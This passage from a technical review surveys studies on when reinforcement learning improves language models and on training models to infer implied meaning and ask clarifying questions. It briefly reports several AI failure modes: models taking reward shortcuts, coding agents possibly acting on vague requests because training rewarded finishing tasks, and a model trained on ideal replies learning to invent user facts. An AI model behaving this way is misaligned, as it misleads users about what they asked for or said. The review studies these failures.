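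Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for a more specific capability that a model needs before training. They trained two base models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After identical reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama 3.2 3B solved 30 percent.

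From the beginning, Qwen checked its results, gave up on failing attempts, set intermediate goals and worked backward from the target more often than Llama did. Gandhi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama on solutions that showed these habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. This time, Llama matched or beat Qwen. It did just as well when all the solutions it had learned from were wrong but showed the same habits. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in the solutions with filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30 to 35 percent.

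Longer responses alone did not help in the filler control, which is good evidence that the habits caused the repair. It's less clear that Llama had lacked the ability, since a short round of fine-tuning may only have made it use an ability it already had. The filler also affected Qwen, which stopped trying the useful habits during reinforcement learning. A poor early round of training can therefore make a later one less effective, even when the model already has the needed capability.

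Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided the question of hidden abilities by controlling all of their models' training data. The models had 100 million parameters and were trained on artificial arithmetic problems set in different contexts, such as a zoo or a school. The pretraining data included problems with up to 20 operations in one context but only two-operation problems in another. Both contexts then appeared equally often in reinforcement learning.

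Reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to the second context when that context made up none or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data. When it made up 1 percent, reinforcement learning succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. The model therefore needed some simple material from the second context during pretraining, but a small amount was enough.

The difficulty of the training problems mattered too. Models pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations extended their abilities when they practiced on problems with 11 to 14, which they could sometimes solve. Practicing on much easier or much harder problems didn't reliably extend their abilities. With the same amount of computation, mid-training on problems of intermediate difficulty followed by reinforcement learning worked better than reinforcement learning alone. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct intermediate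 steps as well as correct answers, the models took fewer shortcuts.

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in seven base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. They mid-trained the models on about 27 billion tokens of selected text, including worked solutions in mathematics, code and science. Mid-training followed by reinforcement learning raised the average score on six reasoning benchmarks from under 12 to between 29 and 42. For most of the base models, reinforcement learning alone raised scores much less, and scores on a difficult math competition stayed near zero.

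Adding science data to mid-training led to gains of 17 to 28 points on a science test during reinforcement learning, while changing the reinforcement learning data made a difference of less than 2 points. But the mid-trained models had extra training in the tested subjects, so part of their advantage came from learning that material directly rather than from a greater capacity to benefit from later training. Runwal and colleagues also varied when they began mid-training one 3B model. The latest starting point worked best, though they note that the later base model may simply have been stronger.

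In a smaller experiment in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a mid-trained model began reinforcement learning 2 points ahead of its counterpart on a test of software repairs and was 2.6 points ahead after 20 steps. Neither model had improved, so the wider lead did not come from gains during reinforcement learning. The paper does not claim that mid-training increases what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

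### Having the parts without combining them

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) distinguishes between a model that lacks a component skill and one that can't combine the skills it has. Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. The test problems required two to four operations in sequence, including both F and G.

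Qu trained three small models differently, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each. The table shows the percentage of combined problems each model solved on a single attempt before and after reinforcement learning.

| Lessons before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
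| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

Three models that had learned F and G separately performed each operation almost perfectly, but two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. The third, Gemma, did learn because it could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave it some successes to learn from. A hundred examples combining F and G gave the other two models a starting point as well.

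A language model may likewise know everything it needs to answer the car-wash question but never combine those facts in an answer. Examples that connect the facts to the answer might help such a model, but more facts would not.

Tests of component skills can also mislead. Some models were trained on one operation, F, by itself and on a second, G, only in 300 examples that combined the two. They failed almost every test of G alone before reinforcement learning, but afterward they solved between 17 and 40 percent of the combined problems. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that testing component skills predicts success any better than checking whether the model ever produces a full solution. The experiments also used small models and two simple operations, and there is no agreed list of the components of intent inference.

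The analogies support the idea that training works better once a model has some relevant ability. They give less support to the claim that training too early leaves a lasting wrong rule. Most of these tasks have exact answers, so a model that isn't ready usually earns no reward and learns nothing. Bansal and colleagues' unlucky run comes closest to learning the wrong thing, but the run ends there, so it doesn't show whether the error would last.

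### Other explanations for the same failures

The regularities in HiToM's templates could mislead a model of any ability, because following them earns the full reward. In that case the data need changing, and a better checkpoint would not help. The training signal may also directly reward the wrong behavior, which a more capable model would probably learn faster.

A model may also fail because fine-tuning made it forget an ability. When Sun and Dredze fine-tuned OLMo-1B on classification tasks, its scores on tasks that require writing fell by 61 percent on average. The model had those abilities before fine-tuning and lost them, or at least lost access to them. The same may have happened to Bai and colleagues' small models. Where researchers made only one run at each size or checkpoint, a failure may also be due to chance.

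The table sorts the main failures described so far by their most likely cause.

| Failure | Most likely cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B ignores what a character saw when the verb gives no hint | Missing ability | Fairly strong for this test, but from one pretraining run |
| Phone agents miss settings that they never opened | Missing information | Strong, because the logs show what they checked |
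| GPT-3 does little better than guessing on implied answers | Ability partly hidden by the test format | Moderate, because examples in the prompt helped |
| Small open models offer feedback that a proud user didn't want | Intention represented but not acted on | Moderate, because steering was barely more effective than the best random change |
| GLM-5.1 notices an impossible premise early but carries on | Inference made but not acted on | Fairly strong, because the replies mention the problem |
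| Chatbots advise walking to the car wash | Inference absent, late or too weak, depending on the model | Moderate, because prompts can change the answer |
| A model tuned with DPO gets worse at timing its questions | Training rewarded something else | Moderate, from checkpoints of one run |
| Coding agents act on requests that are too vague | Training may have rewarded finishing the task | Weak, because nobody tested the training |
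| Belief training doesn't transfer to OpenToM | Shortcuts in the training data, perhaps with a missing ability | Strong for narrow learning, weak for a missing ability |
| Models of 3B or less stop reasoning in writing | Possibly training before the ability | Weak, because their accuracy held up |
| OLMo 2 1B loses accuracy on some belief passages after post-training | Possibly training before the ability | Weak, from one model without a comparison |

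### The missing experiment on intent

No study seems to have tested the whole hypothesis on intent, and the closest ones each omit a necessary part. Yu and colleagues compared base, SFT and DPO versions of the same models, but all the post-training began from a finished base model. They also left out OLMo 2 1B, the size at which the ability is most likely to be missing. Kouwenhoven and colleagues and Rivière and colleagues followed belief tracking through pretraining but did not fine-tune the early checkpoints. The two reinforcement learning studies trained models on beliefs, but only models that had already finished pretraining and instruction tuning.

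OLMo 2 13B would suit the experiment because its checkpoints are public and its belief tracking improves late in pretraining. Researchers could fine-tune an early and a late checkpoint on the same requests, all of which lead to the same response under the literal and intent-based rules. They would then test both on requests where the rules lead to different responses, such as the one about the invitation. Before fine-tuning, they would also train a second copy of the early checkpoint on the missing skill and a third on the same amount of unrelated material. Each version would need several runs with different random seeds.

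To test whether the simpler rule persists, the researchers would also have to resume pretraining after fine-tuning the early checkpoint. They could then compare that model with one trained on the same text and examples but fine-tuned only at the end. If probes showed that both models could now infer the user's purpose, but only the one fine-tuned early still left "See you on Tuesday!" in the invitation, the order of training would probably be the cause.

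## Can intent inference be trained directly?

Most of the training described so far had a broader aim, such as making models helpful, or taught another skill, such as mathematics. Researchers have also trained models directly to infer implied meaning and to ask users questions to find out what they want.

### Preferences between interpretations

In *Rethinking Pragmatics in Large Language Models* (2024), Shengguang Wu, Shusheng Yang and colleagues compared preference optimization with supervised fine-tuning, and favored preference optimization because a social situation often has no single correct interpretation. Suppose a dinner guest looks at her watch and says, "Is that the time?" She may want to go home, or she may not have noticed how late it was. Supervised fine-tuning on the first explanation raises its probability, which leaves less for the second. A preference pair can set a good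 explanation against a bad one, such as "She is asking what time it is", without penalizing other good ones.

DPO turns such a pair into a loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [m(better) − m(worse)])

Here m is the logarithm of how many times more probable an explanation has become since training began, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. At the start, both values of m are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the better explanation becomes twice as probable and the worse one half as probable, the difference is ln 4, and with β = 0.5 the loss falls to 0.41. The loss also falls to 0.41 if the better explanation's probability stays the same and the worse one's drops to a quarter of its starting value. A model can therefore lower the loss by avoiding bad explanations without getting better at finding good ones.

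Shengguang Wu and colleagues found that preference optimization beat supervised tuning across several kinds of implied meaning and barely reduced the models' general ability. They used models from 2024, and a later attempt to replicate the result on newer models, described below, was less successful.

### Written reasoning about the implied meaning

In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) trained models on written reasoning, because a preference between two answers doesn't show a model how to reach the better one. In one of their examples, someone asks John, "Can you make a cake?" and he replies, "Can birds fly?" According to the written reasoning, the answer to John's question is obviously yes, so he means that he can obviously make a cake.

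The training set had about 45,500 questions with indirect answers, each labeled yes or no. Nearly half came from the existing Circa collection. GPT-4o-mini generated the other answers, to questions from Circa and from the dialogues that Ruis and colleagues had used. It also generated the reasoning for each correct label. When the researchers prompted it to justify the wrong label, it usually generated reasoning for the right one, so a linguist wrote 50 templates of mistaken reasoning, such as a claim that the reply is irrelevant.

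In supervised tuning, the models learned to write the good reasoning and then the correct label. For DPO, the researchers paired this output with bad reasoning and the wrong label. Other models learned from the labels alone. The table gives average F1 scores on new items of the same kind. F1 measures accuracy, taking both labels into account, and a perfect score is 100.

| Training | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B |
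|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 70.9 | 69.6 |
| Supervised, labels only | 44.8 | 71.4 | 82.2 |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 82.3 | 78.4 | 93.3 |
| DPO, labels only | 67.9 | 80.8 | 88.5 |
| DPO, with reasoning | 81.9 | 82.1 | 84.2 |

Adding the reasoning helped in five of the six comparisons, and the best Gemma model matched an untuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Sravanthi and colleagues report an average gain of 11 points over training on labels. Without the one comparison in which training on labels had made Llama worse, the average gain is about 6 points.

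The reasoning made Gemma perform worse under DPO. Sravanthi and colleagues cite research showing that DPO tends to lower the probability of the worse answer more than it raises the probability of the better one. Their templates may also have contributed, since a model can recognize 50 stock arguments by their wording without judging whether they are sound.

They also tested Gemma on tasks absent from its training and report an average advantage of 16 points over the models trained on labels. The comparison with the untrained model is more informative. On three tests of whether one sentence follows from another, mostly involving figurative language, supervised training with reasoning raised the average score from 59.0 to 62.3. In one item, the model correctly decided that a girl who "moved as fast as a turtle" was not quick.

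The larger gains are harder to interpret. On a test of what an expression refers to, the score rose from 15.8 to 69.3, but the label-trained model scored only 4.3, which suggests that it often gave no usable answer. Another test covered presuppositions, the things a sentence takes for granted. For example, "Sam has stopped smoking" presupposes that Sam used to smoke. On this test, F1 rose from 17.4 to 44.3, but accuracy averaged over the labels rose only from 50.6 to 57.6 percent. F1 can rise this much when a model merely stops giving the same answer to nearly every item. The 16-point gain is therefore much weaker evidence of transfer than it appears.

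### Comparing a remark with what the speaker could have said

In *PragReST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran both methods on Qwen3 models and developed one of their own. Like the Rational Speech Act model, their method considers what the speaker could have said instead. If Juan were coming to the party, he would probably have said yes, so his remark about work makes it less likely that he is coming.

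The model produced all its own training material. In the run with the 14-billion-parameter model, it wrote 6,000 short situations, each with a question about what someone meant and an answer. It then judged their quality, and the researchers kept the better half. The model answered these questions using a prompt with instructions to compare each remark with plausible alternatives. The researchers then trained it to give the same reasoning without the instructions, using only the 2,759 examples whose answers it had judged correct and a few held back for checking. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning, and the model again judged its own answers. People who reviewed 100 of its judgments agreed with 80.

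A control went through the same stages with a general instruction to reason about the implied meaning. The table shows results for Qwen3 14B on items from Hu and colleagues' seven-task benchmark, the yes-or-no dialogues, and AltPrag.

| Additional training | Seven-task items (%) | Yes-or-no dialogues (%) | AltPrag (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 82.7 | 7.78 |
| Preference optimization on social questions | 77.5 | 83.5 | 7.71 |
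| Reasoning written by GPT-4o-mini | 81.1 | 83.2 | 7.53 |
| Its own reasoning, general instruction | 84.6 | 84.3 | 8.07 |
| Its own reasoning, comparing alternatives | 85.8 | 86.5 | 8.14 |

Neither earlier method generalized well. Preference optimization lowered the 8B model's score on the seven-task items from 73.4 to 67.5 percent. Training on GPT-4o-mini's reasoning raised the 8B model's score on the yes-or-no dialogues by 2.5 points, but the training data included expanded versions of those dialogues.

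These reruns differ from the earlier study. Qwen3 models reason before they answer, so Park and colleagues had to adapt both methods. For preference optimization, they generated reasoning by giving the model the correct answer in advance, so the model may have learned to write justifications instead of working out meanings. Qwen3 had also been through extensive post-training already, so it had less room to improve than the earlier study's small models.

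Park and colleagues' method gained an average of 5.5 points across the two accuracy tests in the table and a third on metonymy. In metonymy, a word stands for something associated with it, as when a waiter says that table six wants the bill. The control gained 3.0 points, so more than half of the improvement came from practicing on implied meaning in general. Comparing alternatives added the clearest benefit on metonymy, where the control scored 76.2 percent and the full method averaged 79.8 over three runs. On the yes-or-no dialogues, the full method averaged 85.1 over three runs, less than a point above the control's single run. The scores on the seven-task items fit a test of 169 items, which would make the difference there only two items.

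The method also improved Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS models by 5 to 7 points, and the Qwen3 models' scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. Because the model wrote its own practice material, success on four outside benchmarks is better evidence of transfer than the earlier studies provide. However, all four benchmarks are in English. They also don't test whether learning one kind of implied meaning helps with another, because the practice material deliberately covered many kinds.

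### A reward for being understood

Children get feedback from how other people respond to what they say, and none of these methods provides that signal. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, tried to reproduce it with two small T5 models from Google, one as the speaker and one as the listener. The speaker reads a passage and writes a summary. The listener, which is not trained during this process, receives the summary and a question about the passage. A program measures how much the listener's answer overlaps with the correct one, and reinforcement learning trains the speaker using this score as the reward.

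Copying the whole passage would be an easy way to be understood, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for length:

score = (1 − λ) × overlap − λ × (summary length / passage length)

Suppose a summary half as long as the passage has an overlap of 0.4, and one 70 percent as long has an overlap of 0.5. The longer summary scores higher when λ = 0.1 (0.38 versus 0.31), but the shorter one scores higher when λ = 0.5 (−0.05 versus −0.10).

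Without a penalty, fine-tuning improved the listener's answers but lengthened the speaker's summaries from about half the passage's length to more than 70 percent of it. A strong length penalty made the speaker leave out words such as "the" and "of", and the listener's answers got worse. The speaker mostly kept these words when the penalty depended on how improbable the summary was under the listener model.

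The reward did not teach the speaker grammar, although Stöpler and colleagues had hoped it would, since their listener answered less accurately when they scrambled the words of a passage. The speaker's scores on BLiMP were close to chance before training and didn't improve. Four more runs started with a speaker trained on only 70 million tokens of text. In these runs, the reward never rose and the speaker soon produced nonsense, much like the models in the previous section that succeeded too rarely to learn from reinforcement.

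Stöpler and colleagues did not test whether either model understood implied meaning, and this version of the game gives the speaker little incentive to learn it. The speaker doesn't see the listener's question, so it can learn what people usually ask about a passage but not what information this listener needs. They suggest showing both models part of the passage, so that the speaker would have to account for what the listener has already seen.

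### Learning what to ask

Shaikh and colleagues found that preference training can make models worse at choosing when to ask questions. In response, *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral 7B to ask better questions, using 500 everyday requests and 100 invented people. One round covers half of the requests and people. For example, June, who owns a small bistro in Brooklyn and loves art and indie music, might ask for a good book to read.

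1. GPT-4 reads June's profile and writes an ideal reply for her.
2. Mistral, which can't see the profile, holds ten conversations with a larger model that plays June. Each has up to three questions.
3. The researchers compute how probable the original Mistral model finds GPT-4's ideal reply after each conversation. They keep the conversation that makes it most probable.
4. Mistral writes its own reply to the request, based on that conversation.
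5. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the questions and the reply, but not on June's answers.

The next round repeats this with the improved model and the other half of the requests and people. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's in 72 percent of cases involving new requests from new people. When other models simulated the people, the best rates were 65 and 62 percent.

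Step 4 was necessary because a model trained only on the questions lost the ability to reply and kept generating questions. Training on GPT-4's ideal replies also failed. Those replies contained facts from the profile that had never come up in the conversation, so the model learned to make up such facts.

Another weakness of the ideal replies is that they can include irrelevant personal details. One person, Zara, is an astrophysicist who has been receiving mysterious letters, and GPT-4's ideal advice for her job interview compares unexpected questions to those letters. A question that uncovered the letters would make this reply more probable, though it would hardly help Zara get the job. Andukuri and colleagues also set the number of questions in each conversation at random, so training covered what to ask but not whether to ask.

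### When is a question worth its cost?

A good question is one whose answer would change what the model does for the better. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define its value as

V = (expected value of the best result after hearing the answer) − (expected value of the best result now)

They give the example of a user who requests a picture of a family having breakfast. There is a 60 percent chance that the picture is for a furniture catalog, where the table matters more than the food, and a 40 percent chance that it is for a cereal advertisement. A picture that features the right thing is worth 10 minutes of the user's time, and one that features the wrong thing is worth 2.

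If the assistant doesn't ask what the picture is for, it should feature the table, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 minutes. If it asks, it can always get 10, so the question is worth 3.2 minutes. If answering takes the user 1.5 minutes, the assistant should ask.

The assistant could also ask what wood the table is made of. Suppose the right wood makes a catalog picture worth 12 minutes but doesn't affect the value of the advertisement. Asking this first raises the expected value to 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 2 = 8.0 minutes, a gain of 1.2, which is less than the time the question takes. Once the user has said that the picture is for a catalog, the same question gains 12 − 10 = 2 minutes, so the assistant should ask it. If the assistant had been 95 percent sure of the catalog from the start, asking about the purpose would have gained only 0.4 minutes.

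The formula earlier in the report covered a guess that is either right or wrong. We can also use this one to rank different questions, and it shows why their order matters.

Pranav M R and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on this principle. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a model rewrite the rest as a short request. A simulated user, given the full description, answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote its own description and was rewarded for the share of hidden details it included. The training set had 290 descriptions. The assistant made 32 attempts at each, and training favored the attempts that recovered more hidden details than average.

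Training raised the share of hidden details recovered from 27.7 to 78.2 percent on 78 new descriptions, with one question allowed per detail. However, the reward includes only part of the calculation above. It weights every hidden detail equally, so the wood of the table counts as much as the purpose of the picture would, and it subtracts nothing for the user's time. Training also fixed the number of questions. When the researchers let the trained assistants decide when to stop, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the details. Practicing with simulated users who might lose patience didn't clearly help the assistants with such users.

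The skill carried over to real people. In a study with 76 participants, each person saw a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, they answered 2.8 questions on average instead of 4.9 and finished in 7.3 minutes instead of 8.9. The image's similarity to the photograph, measured automatically, also improved nearly twice as much over the conversation. But the questions were about 21 words longer, so they took more effort to read and answer.

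Participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they always knew what they wanted. Someone planning a real advertisement may not have decided what they want yet. The study covered only images, so it doesn't show whether the assistant would ask good questions about other work, such as a report for a director.

### Better inference or better use of it?

A model may score higher after training because it has learned to make an inference or because it has started to use one it could already make. The experiments on clarifying questions partly separate these explanations. When Pranav M R and colleagues' assistant had to write its description without asking anything, it recovered 14.8 percent of the hidden details before training and 13.6 percent afterward. The training taught it to get missing information by asking questions, but didn't make it better at inferring what a user had left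 out.

Andukuri and colleagues had the original Mistral model write replies based on the trained model's conversations. These replies beat the ones based on its own conversations in at most 57 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent when the trained model both held the conversations and wrote the replies. Much of the gain therefore came from making better use of the answers. But the original model had never practiced replying after such conversations, so part of the difference may be due to the unfamiliar format.

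Park and colleagues' method seems to train a model to use an ability it already has more than to teach it a new one. In the supervised stage, the model learns from its own correct answers, which it produced by following a script that told it how to reason. Reinforcement learning could then have added something new. Their main comparisons don't include the untrained model with the script in its prompt. If that model did as well as the trained one, the training would mostly have made the model routinely do something it could already do.

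On the seven-task items, training cut missed intentions from 40 to 22 and overly literal readings from 30 to 15, but it did not reduce inferences that the context didn't support. A model that just looked for hidden meanings more often would show the same pattern. To rule this out, a test needs remarks that people mean literally, just as the car-wash tests needed errands that don't require a car. Every yes-or-no dialogue has an implied answer, so a model never loses points on that test for looking for one.

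Sravanthi and colleagues' small models are the most likely to have learned new inferences, because they had the most to learn and a stronger model wrote the reasoning they were trained on. But their low scores before training may reflect trouble with the format, as GPT-3's did. GPT-4o-mini judged the reasoning correct in 29 percent of the trained Gemma model's wrong answers. In one of these, a person is asked about big weekend plans and replies, "I have a number of things to do this weekend". The model correctly wrote that the person probably had significant commitments, but then answered no.

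The researchers replaced the good reasoning in the training data with the mistaken templates, and some scores fell as low as 2. They take this as evidence that the content of the reasoning matters. But guessing between yes and no would score around 50, so a score of 2 means the model either stopped giving usable answers or was almost always wrong. A model that is almost always wrong must still be able to tell the two meanings apart.

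Shengguang Wu and colleagues' comparison can't settle the question either, because preference tuning could teach a model to recognize a better interpretation or just to stop offering literal ones. Linear probes could help distinguish these possibilities. If a probe recovered the intended meaning from the activations equally well before and after training, the training probably changed how the model uses that information.
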